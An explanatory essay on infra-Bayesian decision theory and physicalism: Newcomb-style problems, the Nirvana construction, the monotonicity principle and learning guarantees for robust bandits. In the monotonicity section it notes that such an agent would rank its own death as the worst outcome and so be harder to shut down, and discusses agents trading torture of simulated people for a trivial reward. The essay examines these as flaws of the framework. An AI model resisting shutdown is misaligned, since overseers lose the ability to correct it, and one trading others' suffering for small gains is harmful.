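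| Agent's choice | Payoff if Omega predicted one-boxing | Payoff if Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10 | 0 |
| Two-boxing | 11 | 1 |

An agent that follows causal decision theory compares actions by their effects. It two-boxes, because its choice can't change what is already in the box and two-boxing yields 1 more in either case. An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own choice as evidence about the world, so it one-boxes. One-boxers leave with 10 and two-boxers with 1.

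A maximin agent doesn't automatically do better. Suppose its credal set contains two environments, "box full" and "box empty". One-boxing is worth 0 in the worst case and two-boxing is worth 1, so the agent two-boxes and gets 1. Assigning probabilities to the two environments wouldn't help, because if the box is full with probability p, one-boxing is worth 10p and two-boxing is worth 10p + 1.

The worst case for one-boxing is an empty box, which Omega's accuracy rules out. The agent can't remove "box empty" from its set, since the box will be empty if it two-boxes. An ordinary hypothesis also can't require the prediction to match the choice, because it bases the probability of each event on earlier events, and Omega makes its prediction before the agent acts.

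### The Nirvana construction

Kosoy and Appel solve this by giving Murphy a reason to keep the prediction accurate. They start with a policy-dependent environment, in which the probability of the next observation may depend on the agent's policy as well as on the history and the latest action. For each policy the agent could have, they make a copy of the environment that treats that policy as the agent's, even if the agent follows a different one. Each copy is an ordinary environment, because its policy is hard-coded and its observation probabilities depend only on the history and the latest action.

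The Nirvana construction then adds a rule that if the agent ever acts against the hard-coded policy, the history ends with a special observation called Nirvana, which counts as infinite reward. The agent's hypothesis is the set of all these copies, and Murphy picks one of them as usual.

Newcomb's problem needs two copies, one for each prediction:

| Agent's choice | Payoff if "one-boxing" is hard-coded | Payoff if "two-boxing" is hard-coded | Worst case |
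|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | 10 | infinite | 10 |
| Two-boxing | infinite | 1 | 1 |

Murphy never picks a copy that leads to Nirvana, so his copy always matches the agent's real choice. One-boxing is now worth 10 and two-boxing 1, so the agent one-boxes.

The construction also works for predictors that make mistakes, because the mistakes can be part of the environment. Suppose Omega reads the agent's policy correctly with probability q. One-boxing is then worth 10q and two-boxing 1 + 10(1 − q), so one-boxing is better if q is above 0.55.

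Murphy must always have some way to avoid Nirvana. If a policy left him none, it would have infinite value, and the agent would neglect everything else for a reward that never arrives. Choosing between one-boxing and two-boxing by an internal coin toss would be such a policy, since the toss might contradict either prediction. Kosoy and Appel therefore allow only deterministic policies. The agent can still use a random device if the device belongs to the environment and using it counts as an action. This covers a version of the problem "Death in Damascus" in which Death waits in whichever city he predicts the agent will visit, but the agent can pay for a coin toss that Death can't foresee.

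### Choosing a policy in advance

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that had the highest expected utility before it observed anything. Alignment researchers proposed UDT for problems like Newcomb's, but Kosoy says nobody had fully formalised it before infra-Bayesianism. The overview page of the 2020 sequence *Infra-Bayesianism* lists an implementation of UDT among the natural consequences of infra-Bayesianism.

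The theorem behind this claim concerns a set S of policy-dependent environments. Kosoy and Appel translate S into a belief function by recording what each environment in S would do under each policy. They prove that the best policies under this belief function are exactly those that maximise

min { E_{e,π}(U) : e ∈ S },

the lowest expected utility over the environments in S (strictly an infimum, because S may be infinite). If S contains a single environment, this is UDT. Otherwise it is a maximin version of UDT.

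The theorem requires that changes to the policy in the very distant future have little effect on what happens now. A repeated Newcomb's problem meets this condition if Omega fills the box when it predicts that the agent will one-box for the next 100 rounds, but not if Omega fills it only for agents that will one-box forever. Without such a condition, there might be no best policy. For example, suppose a predictor pays 1 − 1/n in the first round to an agent that will first press a button in round n, and nothing to an agent that will never press it. Whichever round the agent chooses, a later one would pay more.

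UDT differs most clearly from causal and evidential decision theory in counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $1 million, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying costs $100 and brings nothing, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing. UDT recommends paying, because before the toss a policy of paying has an expected value of $500,000 − $50 = $499,950, while refusing is worth nothing.

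With the Nirvana construction, an infra-Bayesian agent pays. If Murphy picked the copy with "refuse" hard-coded, a paying agent would get nothing after tails. But the coin lands heads half the time, and the agent's payment would then contradict the prediction and lead to Nirvana, so Murphy has to pick the copy with "pay" hard-coded.

The update rule from the previous section keeps the agent to this policy after it sees heads. In the copy with "pay" hard-coded, the offset holds the $500,000 that tails contributed to the expected payoff. Before rescaling, paying is worth $500,000 − $50 in that copy and infinity in the other. Refusing is worth infinity in the "pay" copy and 0 in the other, so paying still has the better worst case. Readers who were unconvinced that an agent should keep to its earlier plans will probably be unconvinced here too, since this agent gives up $100 for the sake of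 a tails outcome that it knows didn't happen.

Evidential decision theory also goes wrong in XOR blackmail, a problem that causal decision theory gets right. An honest predictor sends the agent a letter demanding money. It does so if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the agent's house has termites, or the agent would pay if it received the letter. An agent that receives the letter and pays can infer that its house has no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. But a policy of paying doesn't affect whether the house has termites, and it costs the agent money whenever the house has none. UDT and the infra-Bayesian theory both recommend refusing.

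### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal hypotheses

The Nirvana construction works only if a false prediction has some chance of being exposed. Kosoy and Appel divide belief functions into classes to distinguish the cases where it works from those where it doesn't. Belief functions in every class must meet the same general conditions, such as closure, convexity and the limit on effects from the distant future.

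- A belief function is **causal** if every a-measure in its sets comes from some environment (possibly with a weight and an offset) that gives a member of Θ(π) for every policy π. Causal belief functions may include Nirvana.
- A belief function is **pseudocausal** if it doesn't include Nirvana and meets the following condition. Take any a-measure (m, b) in Θ(π). If every history to which m gives positive weight is also possible under another policy π′, then (m, b) must belong to Θ(π′) as well.
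- A belief function is **acausal** if it doesn't include Nirvana. It need not meet any further condition, so the pseudocausal belief functions are a special case.

Suppose switching from policy π to π′ changes the agent's behaviour only after histories of probability zero. The pseudocausal condition requires that Murphy can still produce the same outcome as before.

Kosoy and Appel prove that adding Nirvana in the right places turns any pseudocausal belief function into a causal one, and that removing it restores the original. Pseudocausal problems are therefore the ones the construction can express with ordinary environments. They include Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging, XOR blackmail and Death in Damascus. In counterfactual mugging, for example, an agent that pays hands over $100 half the time, which can't happen to an agent that refuses. The two policies share no possible outcomes,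 so the pseudocausal condition holds trivially.

### Transparent Newcomb

In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. Omega puts 10 in the second box if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing that box full. A policy now specifies what the agent chooses if the second box is full and what it chooses if the second box is empty.

| Choice if full | Choice if empty | Payoff with a perfect predictor | Worst case with Nirvana |
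|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 10 | 0 |
| One-box | Two-box | 10 | 1 |
| Two-box | One-box | 0 | 0 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 1 | 1 |

UDT recommends either of the first two policies. With the Nirvana construction, the second and fourth policies tie at 1, so the agent may settle on always two-boxing.

The construction fails because Murphy can choose a false prediction that the agent never contradicts. Suppose the agent follows the second policy, but Murphy picks the copy with "always two-box" hard-coded. The box is then empty, the agent two-boxes as predicted, and it gets 1. The agent would contradict the prediction only if it saw a full box, and the prediction ensures that the box is empty.

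This violates the pseudocausal condition. The history "see an empty box, take both" belongs to the set for "always two-box". An agent that two-boxes only when the box is empty could also produce this history, so the condition requires that agent's set to include it. But a perfect predictor would never show that agent an empty box.

A small chance of error restores the right answer. Suppose Omega wrongly fills the box, or wrongly leaves it empty, with probability 0.01. If Murphy again hard-codes "always two-box", the agent has a 1 per cent chance of seeing a full box, one-boxing and reaching Nirvana. So Murphy has to hard-code the agent's real policy, which is worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1 = 9.91. Always two-boxing is worth only 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1. The same reasoning works for any positive error rate, but at exactly zero the better policy is worth only 1 instead of nearly 10.

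Perfect prediction isn't always a problem. Suppose Omega instead fills the box if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it *empty*. An agent that would do so can't be shown an empty box, because it would immediately prove the prediction false by one-boxing. Murphy therefore has to fill the box, and the agent can take both boxes and leave with 11. The agent avoids the empty box by committing to a choice that would be worse if the box were empty. In the original version, it has to be willing to leave 1 behind when the box is full, or the box won't be filled. If Omega falsely predicts that the agent would take both boxes, the box is empty, and the agent never gets to show what it would have done with a full one.

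### Repairs and the question of fairness

There are two ways to extend the construction to perfect transparent Newcomb. One is to let events have infinitesimal probability, greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number. The agent has an infinitesimal chance of seeing the full box and reaching Nirvana, and Murphy avoids even an infinitesimal chance of Nirvana. Kosoy and Appel show that every acausal belief function can be translated this way, but the mathematics becomes much more complicated.

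The other repair is to make the agent explore by having a biased coin occasionally reverse its intention. Omega predicts the intention, sees how the coin has landed, and fills the box if it expects the agent to end up one-boxing. If Omega wrongly predicts that the agent will intend to two-box whatever it sees, and the coin reverses the intention, Omega expects one-boxing and fills the box. The agent sees the full box and intends to one-box. This contradicts the prediction and leads to Nirvana, even though the coin makes the agent take both boxes. Learning algorithms often need random exploration anyway, but Kosoy called both repairs "a little hacky" and knew of no deep reason for adopting either.

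An agent can also use an acausal belief function without translating it into a set of environments. It then gets the right answer in transparent Newcomb without infinitesimals or exploration. But its hypothesis no longer has the usual form, in which an environment responds to actions with observations.

Kosoy's other suggestion is to accept pseudocausality as a condition of fairness. No decision theory can succeed in every problem, because Omega could always punish agents for following that theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on the algorithm it uses to decide. Kosoy's condition is that the environment must not punish the agent for what it would do in situations that have probability zero. She was not sure this was good enough.

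The excluded cases are idealisations, since nobody could know that a real predictor never errs. However, an agent with a limit on its rewards has similar trouble with predictors that are very good but imperfect. If Nirvana has a finite value, that value has to be about 900 before Murphy prefers the accurate prediction in transparent Newcomb with an error rate of 1 per cent, and about 9 million with an error rate of one in a million. Kosoy and Appel also consider a version where Nirvana gives the maximum ordinary reward in every later round. They find it mathematically cleaner, but it can't enforce predictions about situations that are very unlikely or very far in the future.

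### Is the infinite reward an artificial device?

Kosoy defends the agent's belief that falsifying a prediction would earn it infinite reward, which seems badly mistaken, on the grounds that the belief never conflicts with anything the agent observes. The predictor is assumed to be accurate, so the agent never sees a false prediction and never tests its belief about what would follow one. This defence depends on the agent's hypothesis being true. If the predictor can err and the hypothesis rules out errors, the true environment is not in the agent's set, and the usual guarantee doesn't apply.

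Kosoy also found a more natural way to express the same idea. A hypothesis can describe what happens after each action with a credal set, and one can allow this set to be empty, which means that the hypothesis rules out every continuation. The minimum over an empty set is infinity by convention, so an event that the hypothesis rules out has infinite value without an added reward. This removes most of the objection, because the hypothesis is meant to encode that Omega is never wrong. The translation theorem leads to a similar conclusion, since one can remove Nirvana from a causal belief function without changing the value of any policy.

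A different objection is that nothing in the construction favours worst-case reasoning. An optimistic agent could judge each policy by its best case and give a false prediction a value of minus infinity. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing would then be worth 10 and two-boxing 1, as before. Kosoy agrees that this works. The penalty has to be paired with optimism, though, because a worst-case agent would value every policy at minus infinity and have no reason to prefer any of them.

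She still chooses the worst case because it gives a guarantee that an optimist lacks. In the guessing game, an optimist that knows only the rule for the even bits would guess in the odd rounds too, and an opponent could hold its average to 0.5, below the 0.8 that maximin guarantees. The reason to prefer maximin therefore comes from the parts of the world that the agent can't describe, not from predictor problems alone.

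### Learning from the value of each action

Reinforcement learning algorithms often estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that when the environment depends on the agent's policy, such value-based learners can converge only to "ratifiable" policies and may fail to converge to an optimal one. A policy is ratifiable if its actions still look best given that the agent is following that policy.

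A repeated Newcomb's problem shows how this can happen. Suppose the learner one-boxes with probability p in each round. Omega knows p but can't foresee the random choice, so it fills the box with probability p. One-boxing then earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 1, so the learner finds that two-boxing earns more, whatever p is. As the learner lowers p, the box is full less often, until the learner earns about 1 per round. Always one-boxing would earn 10 per round, but it isn't ratifiable, because two-boxing would look better to an agent that always one-boxed.

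An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this by comparing the values of whole policies, and the same 2026 paper reports a simulation in which one such agent one-boxed. However, the theorems on UDT assume that the agent already has the right hypothesis about Omega. Kosoy and Appel call their analysis of predictor problems "cheating, in a sense" for this reason. They find it more interesting to ask whether an agent with a broad prior could learn the right hypothesis by facing the same problem repeatedly. Kosoy said in the interview that it could, if the problem is finite and pseudocausal and the agent's prior includes a suitable hypothesis. The agent's average payoff would then approach UDT's.

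## Agents inside the world they model: infra-Bayesian physicalism

In all the problems so far, the agent and its environment are separate systems that exchange actions and observations. A real agent, however, is a physical object inside its environment. The world existed before the agent and will outlast it, and the laws of physics make no reference to its sensors. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research organisation, named the problem of how such an agent should learn about the world that contains it "naturalized induction". *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes a solution in which the agent describes the world from outside and then looks for itself in that description.

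### Bridge rules

Kosoy and Appel call the usual division between agent and environment "Cartesian". A Cartesian agent can't adopt the laws of physics as a hypothesis on their own, because the laws describe particles and fields, while the agent needs to predict pixels. It has to add bridge rules, which say where in the universe it is, which physical states produce which observations, and how its actions change the physical state. These rules probably take longer to write down than the laws. This is a problem for an agent whose prior favours simple hypotheses, because the true hypothesis is no longer simple.

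Kosoy and Appel consider long bridge rules a problem even though the agent has to learn them only once. If the rules take a thousand bits to describe, Solomonoff induction should need only about a thousand bits' worth of mistakes to learn them, but they say practical algorithms can suffer far more from long hypotheses. They also think the added length shows that the agent is using its prior badly. At the start, the agent finds it about as plausible that it is a cloud of dust in space as that it is a robot, because the bridge rules for either are about equally long.

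Suppose someone throws a towel over an agent's camera. If the agent describes the world in pixels, the hypothesis "physics works as usual until every pixel is black, and then one of its constants doubles" is barely longer than "physics works as usual", so the agent takes it seriously. In the language of physics, the same exception would be extremely complicated because it would have to pick out one particular camera among all the matter in the universe. Kosoy gave Filan another example in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a second AXRP interview from 2022. The theory of evolution gains support from explaining why we exist, but a Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it can't count that explanation as evidence for the theory.

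### Joint beliefs about physics and computation

A physicalist hypothesis involves two sets, Φ and Γ. Φ contains the possible states or histories of the physical universe. It can differ between hypotheses, so its elements may describe atoms in one and quantum fields in another. Γ contains the possible "computational universes", each of which assigns an output to every program on a fixed list. With three programs that each output one bit, Γ has eight members. Only one of them is correct, but an agent with limited computing power may not know which. Programs that never halt are also assigned outputs, which causes no problem because the agent could never observe anything that contradicts them.

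The hypothesis is a joint belief about computations and the physical world, expressed as a set of distributions over pairs of a computational universe and a physical state. The probabilities in each distribution may add up to less than one, which makes the set a variant of the infradistributions described earlier. Most of the information is in how the two parts are related. For example, before I run a program on my computer, I may not know which digit will appear on the screen, but I know that it will be the program's output.

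Such a hypothesis doesn't refer to the agent's point of view. The agent finds itself using its own source code, a program that takes a history and returns an action. If the physical universe runs this program on a history that ends in a red room, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent can more or less ignore hypotheses in which its program never runs, so a theory that explains its existence has more influence on its choices.

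### When a universe runs a program

All this depends on knowing which programs a universe runs. Kosoy's informal test is to ask whether the physical world would look different if the program had a different output. Consider a single program that outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp whose colour is the whole of physics. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output, but it knows how likely each colour is given each output:

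| | Lamp is green | Lamp is red |
|---|---|---|
| If the output is 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| If the output is 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Smaller of the two | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The last row adds up to 0.5, and this overlap is the highest probability the agent can give to the program not running. The lamp behaves as if it flipped a fair coin. On heads it shows the output, with green for 0 and red for 1, and on tails it ignores the output and turns green with probability 0.6. If both rows were the same, the overlap would be 1 and the program might not be running. If the lamp were always green for 0 and always red for 1, the overlap would be 0 and the program would certainly be running.

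The bridge transform extends this to any number of programs. It adds a set α to each pair of a computational universe y and a physical state x. This set contains y and the other computational universes that the physical world does not distinguish from y. For a one-bit program, α contains both outputs if the program isn't running and only the true output if it is. With more programs, α can also represent partial facts, such as that two programs have the same output.

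A distribution over triples (y, α, x) must pass a test for every function s that maps each computational universe to itself or to another. The test is to apply s to y, delete the cases where the new y falls outside α, ignore α in what remains, and check that the original hypothesis allows the result. In other words, one can change mathematical facts freely wherever the physical world does not depend on them. In the lamp example, any probability on "green, not running" must therefore be possible under both outputs, which limits it to 0.3, and the same reasoning limits "red, not running" to 0.2.

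An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis makes the test useless. If the agent is certain that the program's output is 0, the hypothesis rules out changing it to 1 whatever the lamp does, so the program always counts as running. For example, the universe would always count as running "2 + 2". For the test to be meaningful, the agent must be uncertain about the program's output without assigning probabilities to it. The agent needs the same kind of uncertainty about its own actions to compare policies.

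### Caring only about computations

The agent's values can't refer directly to Φ, because each hypothesis has its own Φ. Using translation rules to refer to it would reintroduce bridge rules. Kosoy and Appel instead define a loss L(y, α), which depends only on what programs output and which of them run. The agent picks the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

A selfish agent evaluates the histories on which its own program runs. An agent that wants diamonds starts from a theory of physics that defines "diamond", and wants the universe to run the computations that make up a world with many diamonds. It can therefore care about diamonds it never sees, but it can't care whether they are real or simulated, because the same computation runs in both cases.

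The number of copies of a program doesn't matter either. Two servers running the same program in different rooms look like two copies, but it's hard to say how many there are if the servers stand side by side, or if a single machine performs every step twice to catch errors. Kosoy told Filan that there is no such number, and that the universe either runs the program on a given input or doesn't.

The agent also treats actions as under its control only if they follow from real memories. If someone simulates it with a false past, its program runs on the final history but not on all the earlier stages of that history, so the agent treats the simulation's actions as outside its control. Otherwise it could never rely on its memory, and so could never learn.

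### The monotonicity principle

This construction has a consequence that Kosoy called the "most controversial" part of the framework: running more computations can never make things worse by the agent's lights. Suppose a selfish agent can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. Write L(R) for its loss if only the red-room computation runs, and similarly for the others. Leaving aside what the programs output, the principle requires

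L(neither) ≥ L(R) ≥ L(both) and L(neither) ≥ L(G) ≥ L(both).

The agent can prefer red to green or green to red, but it can't prefer seeing nothing to seeing either.

This is because the test can never rule out that a program is running, since if α contains only the true output, there is no other output to try. The test only limits how likely the program is *not* to be running. Suppose a program simulates someone in pain, and the agent assigns a loss of 10 if it runs and 0 if it doesn't. Even if the lamp ignores the program completely, Murphy can choose a world where it runs somewhere unseen. The worst-case loss is 10 whether or not the agent starts the program, so the agent will start it for even the smallest reward. If we write down a loss function that violates the principle, the agent will instead act on one in which each situation is as bad as the worst situation where at least the same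 programs run.

Kosoy and Appel built the transform this way so that a more detailed description of the world would narrow the agent's beliefs and never overturn them. For example, a hypothesis about tennis balls may turn out to be a coarse description of a world of atoms, and the atoms may run programs that could not be inferred from the tennis balls. The coarse description therefore has to leave open that any program might be running. Kosoy suspects that learning depends on this property.

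The result is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that some experiences are bad, since people can easily imagine lives and worlds worse than nothing. It implies that death is the worst possible outcome for a selfish agent, which also makes the agent harder to shut down. For an unselfish agent, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it values, and adding a separate world full of misery can never be a loss.

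Kosoy and Appel list four possible responses. They find it most plausible that humans are not perfect physicalists, so a theory of human values would need something extra, such as a rule about which of several copies one expects to be. A second possibility is that the formalism is wrong. A third is that an agent can never be certain that death is the end, and what looks like a preference for death is a belief that something better might follow it. The fourth response is to accept the principle. They add that an AI that learned a person's values and forced them into this form would probably still serve that person well. It would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, or if it had a reason to create several disconnected worlds, some of them bad. This is little reassurance, since a compromise between people with opposed values might supply such a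 reason, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

### Does the problem come from physicalism?

David Matolcsi argues in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) that the problem already arises from worst-case reasoning itself. His argument needs one moral assumption, that the badness of torturing n perfect copies of a person in exactly the same way grows more slowly than n. It is hard to believe, for instance, that torture in a simulation becomes twice as bad if the computer runs each step twice as a check.

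Suppose an agent can create a person and torture him for a hundred years, and in return a child gets an ice cream. Let the badness of n identical tortures be 1,000√n, and let the ice cream be worth 1. If there are no other copies, the torture has a badness of 1,000 and the agent refuses. However, an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about whatever it knows nothing about, such as the inside of quarks. If the worst case is that a million copies of this torture are already happening there, one more adds only about 0.5, and the agent accepts. The ice cream keeps its full value because the worst case doesn't include copies of the happy child. An ordinary Bayesian might also believe in a vast universe full of copies, but would see no reason to expect more tortures than ice creams in it.

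Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be happening out of sight. I think this is right, and the earlier meteor example shows why. If the agent gives a weight of 0.01 to a hypothesis that rules out hidden copies, the torture counts as a loss of at least 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and the agent refuses. Ordinary infra-Bayesianism permits such hypotheses. The 2021 version of physicalism doesn't, because the bridge transform restores the possibility of hidden copies in every hypothesis. Matolcsi's argument therefore shows that a careless prior could easily lead to the same conclusion, but the principle is unavoidable only in physicalism.

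Another possible solution is to count every copy in full. Matolcsi grants that this would work, though physicalism would need to be reworked because it doesn't define how many copies there are.

A commenter on his post proposed changing Murphy's aims instead. Pessimism makes sense where people have already arranged things well, because random changes to a city or a human body nearly always do harm, but in a minefield they may do good. The commenter's "Meso-Bayesianism" would set utility to zero at the state that random change leads to, and let Murphy push towards zero from either side. This would stop Murphy from inventing hidden hells. But the theory would lose its main attraction, because the value of a policy would no longer be a lower bound on what the agent can expect when utility is below zero.

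### A bridge transform without monotonicity

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a post by Marcus Ogren that credits Kosoy with the mathematics, removes the principle by changing the transform. The new "conservative" version keeps only those cases from the old one in which as little as possible is running, along with whatever the test then requires. In the lamp example, the program now runs with probability at most 0.5. If running it adds a loss of 10, the worst-case expected loss is 5, and it falls to 0 if the lamp ignores the program, so the agent now has a reason not to run it. A selfish agent's loss function can also now take all its copies into account, whereas the original judged a universe only by the best-off copy.

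Kosoy and Appel had mentioned a repair of this kind in 2021 as an easy way to escape the principle, but they objected that it spoils the transform's behaviour under refinement. The conservative transform does have this defect. For example, in a physical world with only one possible state, an agent that knows nothing about a one-bit program's output concludes that the program isn't running, since nothing physical depends on the output. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, the program counts as running, and the loss rises from 0 to 10. Everywhere else in the theory, ruling out possibilities can only improve the worst case. Ogren's post presents monotonicity as resolved. I think we now have to choose between two awkward properties, the monotonicity principle and this behaviour under refinement, and nobody has shown how much the latter matters for learning.

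### Quantum mechanics, logic and the missing guarantees

The framework has been tested once on a question from physics. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops an idea that Kosoy sketched to Filan. In quantum mechanics one usually can't measure two quantities, such as position and momentum, at the same time. In her account the universe measures all such quantities at once. Each quantity on its own has the probabilities that standard quantum theory gives it, and the hypothesis leaves the correlations between them entirely open. Several of the proofs rely on monotonicity, so it isn't clear how much of the interpretation still holds under the conservative transform.

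Infra-Bayesian logic treats sets of distributions as statements that one can combine. "And" is the intersection of two sets, and "or" is the convex hull of their union. To evaluate a policy, physicalist agents already intersect their beliefs with the statement "my program follows this policy". The new transform produces beliefs about computation, and Ogren's post proves that combining such beliefs with either operation gives beliefs of the same kind.

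But the logic is weaker than ordinary logic. Suppose one statement puts a coin's chance of heads at exactly 0.2 and another puts it at exactly 0.8. "One or the other" becomes the whole range from 0.2 to 0.8, which allows a chance of 0.5 even though neither statement does. Negation is weaker still. Denying that the chance lies between 0.4 and 0.6 should leave only the chances below 0.4 and above 0.6, but convexity adds back everything in between, so the denial excludes nothing. Adding averages to a set never changes what a maximin agent does with that set alone, but it can change what the agent does after combining the set with another belief.

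Physicalism also lacks a theory of learning. In 2022 Kosoy had proved no bounds on a physicalist agent's loss, though she expected simple ones to hold. For example, if a harmless experiment would reveal which universe the agent is in, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. Three years later, Ogren called the lack of a connection to learning theory the biggest gap in the framework. It is still unsettled what regret should mean for an agent with no boundary between itself and its environment. The guarantees that Kosoy and others have proved are for agents that have this boundary.

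## What an infra-Bayesian agent can be proved to learn

The 2020 theory defines the best policy for an agent with a given set of partial hypotheses, but an agent can follow that policy and never come to act on the true hypothesis. A guarantee of learning has to limit how much the agent loses by not knowing the true hypothesis from the start. Since 2024, Kosoy, Appel and Pathak have proved such limits for several classes of partial hypotheses, in a form that allows comparison with standard results about ordinary hypotheses.

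### When a class of hypotheses is learnable

The definition of learning applies to an agent that acts forever but discounts future rewards. The reward in round n is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is slightly below 1, and the total is multiplied by 1 − γ to keep utility between 0 and 1. The first 100 rounds carry about 63 per cent of the weight if γ is 0.99, as do the first 10,000 rounds if γ is 0.9999. So as γ approaches 1, the rewards an agent gives up during a fixed period of exploration reduce its utility by less and less.

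Let Lᵢ(π) be the lower expectation of this utility under hypothesis i when the agent follows policy π. The regret of π under hypothesis i is

Regᵢ(π) = max { Lᵢ(π′) : π′ any policy } − Lᵢ(π).

The introductory sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* applies the usual definition of learnability to this regret. A class of hypotheses is learnable if one can choose a policy for each γ, without knowing which hypothesis is true, so that the regret under every hypothesis in the class tends to 0 as γ tends to 1. If each hypothesis contains a single environment, this is the ordinary definition. Traps can make a class unlearnable under either definition, as with the two environments where the first step determines every later reward.

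An agent that maximises V(π), the average of its worst cases weighted by the prior, learns any learnable countable class, as long as every hypothesis has positive weight. The maximum in the formula for regret doesn't depend on what the agent does, so maximising V(π) also minimises the agent's average regret over the prior. If some family of policies learns the class, its average regret tends to 0, and the optimal policy's average regret is no larger. The regret under each hypothesis is at most the average divided by that hypothesis's weight, so it tends to 0 too. For example, if the average is 0.0001, the regret under a hypothesis of weight 0.01 is at most 0.01.

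Some broad classes of hypotheses are learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* reports a theorem of Kosoy's about worlds with finitely many hidden states, where each hypothesis gives a credal set for the next state after every action. A class of such hypotheses is learnable if the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does. But the definition of learnability doesn't limit how long learning takes, so a learnable class can take far longer to learn than any real agent has.

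### Robust bandits

Learning speeds are easiest to study in bandit problems, where pulling an arm doesn't change how the arms can behave later. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced an infra-Bayesian version, now called the robust bandit. It has a set of arms, a set of possible outcomes, a known reward r(x, y) for outcome y from arm x, and a known class of hypotheses. Each hypothesis h gives every arm x a credal set h(x) of distributions over outcomes.

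Kosoy and Pathak describe the problem as a game between a learner and an adversary. Before the first round, the adversary picks a true hypothesis h* from the class and doesn't reveal it. Each of the T rounds then has three steps:

1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in h*(x).
3. That distribution produces an outcome y, which the learner sees, and the learner earns r(x, y).

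The adversary may pick a different distribution every time and may react to everything the learner has done so far. The value of an arm under h is the lowest expected reward the adversary can impose on it, and the value of h is the value of its best arm:

v_h(x) = min { E_P[r(x, y)] : P ∈ h(x) }, V_h = max { v_h(x) : x any arm }.

If V* is the value of the true hypothesis, the learner's regret is

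R_T = T V* − (expected total reward).

The benchmark is what a player could guarantee if they knew h* but not the adversary's choices. Learning succeeds if R_T grows more slowly than T, because the regret per round then tends to 0 or below.

Suppose there are two arms, A and B, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. Arm B gives 1 with probability 0.5. The class contains two hypotheses about arm A. Under the "loose" hypothesis, the probability that A gives 1 is between 0.4 and 0.9, and under the "tight" one it is between 0.7 and 0.9.

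| Hypothesis | Value of arm A | Value of arm B | Value of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tight | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Suppose the loose hypothesis is true and the game lasts 10,000 rounds. A learner that always pulls B has an expected total reward of 5,000 and no regret. One that always pulls A has an expected total reward between 4,000 and 9,000, so its regret is between −4,000 and 1,000. Regret can be negative because the adversary doesn't have to minimize the learner's reward.

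The adversary can also try to mislead the learner. For 100 rounds it lets A pay with probability 0.7, as if the tight hypothesis were true, and from then on with probability 0.4. A learner that pulled A in every round would expect 70 + 3,960 = 4,030, a regret of 970. A better method is to pull whichever arm has the higher average so far. With this method, the learner switches to B after about 200 bad rounds, when A's average has fallen to 0.5. By then A has paid about 150 in 300 rounds, which is what B would have paid. The adversary has gained nothing, because the high payouts it needed to mislead the learner offset the low ones that followed.

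*Performance guarantees* uses this idea to prove that every class of robust bandits with finitely many arms is learnable. The learner pulls the arm with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. Whatever the adversary does, the arm with the highest value averages at least V* in the long run. The learner switches away from any arm whose average drops below V*, so the learner's average can't stay below V* either. It can achieve this without ever finding out which hypothesis is true.

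### Infinitely many arms

A learner that has to try every arm learns slowly when there are many arms. For ordinary bandits with K unrelated arms, the best possible regret is of order √(KT), so with a million arms the bound is useless until about the millionth round. The usual remedy is to assume that the arms are related. In a linear bandit, each arm is a list of D numbers, and its expected reward is a linear function of them. Regret is then of order D√T, up to logarithmic factors, even with infinitely many arms.

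Kosoy's class generalises the linear bandit. In the version that Kosoy and Pathak study, arms are points in one ball, outcomes are points in another, and the reward is linear in both. A hypothesis is a set of linear equations that relate the arm to the average outcome. The adversary may choose any distribution over outcomes whose average satisfies these equations.

For example, let an arm be a number x between −1 and 1, and let an outcome be a point (y₁, y₂) in a disc of radius 1, with a reward of y₁ + y₂. Each hypothesis has the form y₁ = θx, with θ unknown and between −0.6 and 0.6. Once the learner has picked x, this equation defines a vertical line, and the adversary can put the average outcome at any point of the line inside the disc. If θ is 0.6, the arm x = 1 gives the line y₁ = 0.6, where the lowest possible y₂ is −0.8, so the arm's value is −0.2. The arm x = 0 has a value of −1, and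 x = −1 has a value of −1.4. If θ is −0.6, the best arm is x = −1 instead. The learner therefore has to find out the sign of θ, but it doesn't need to model how y₂ is chosen.

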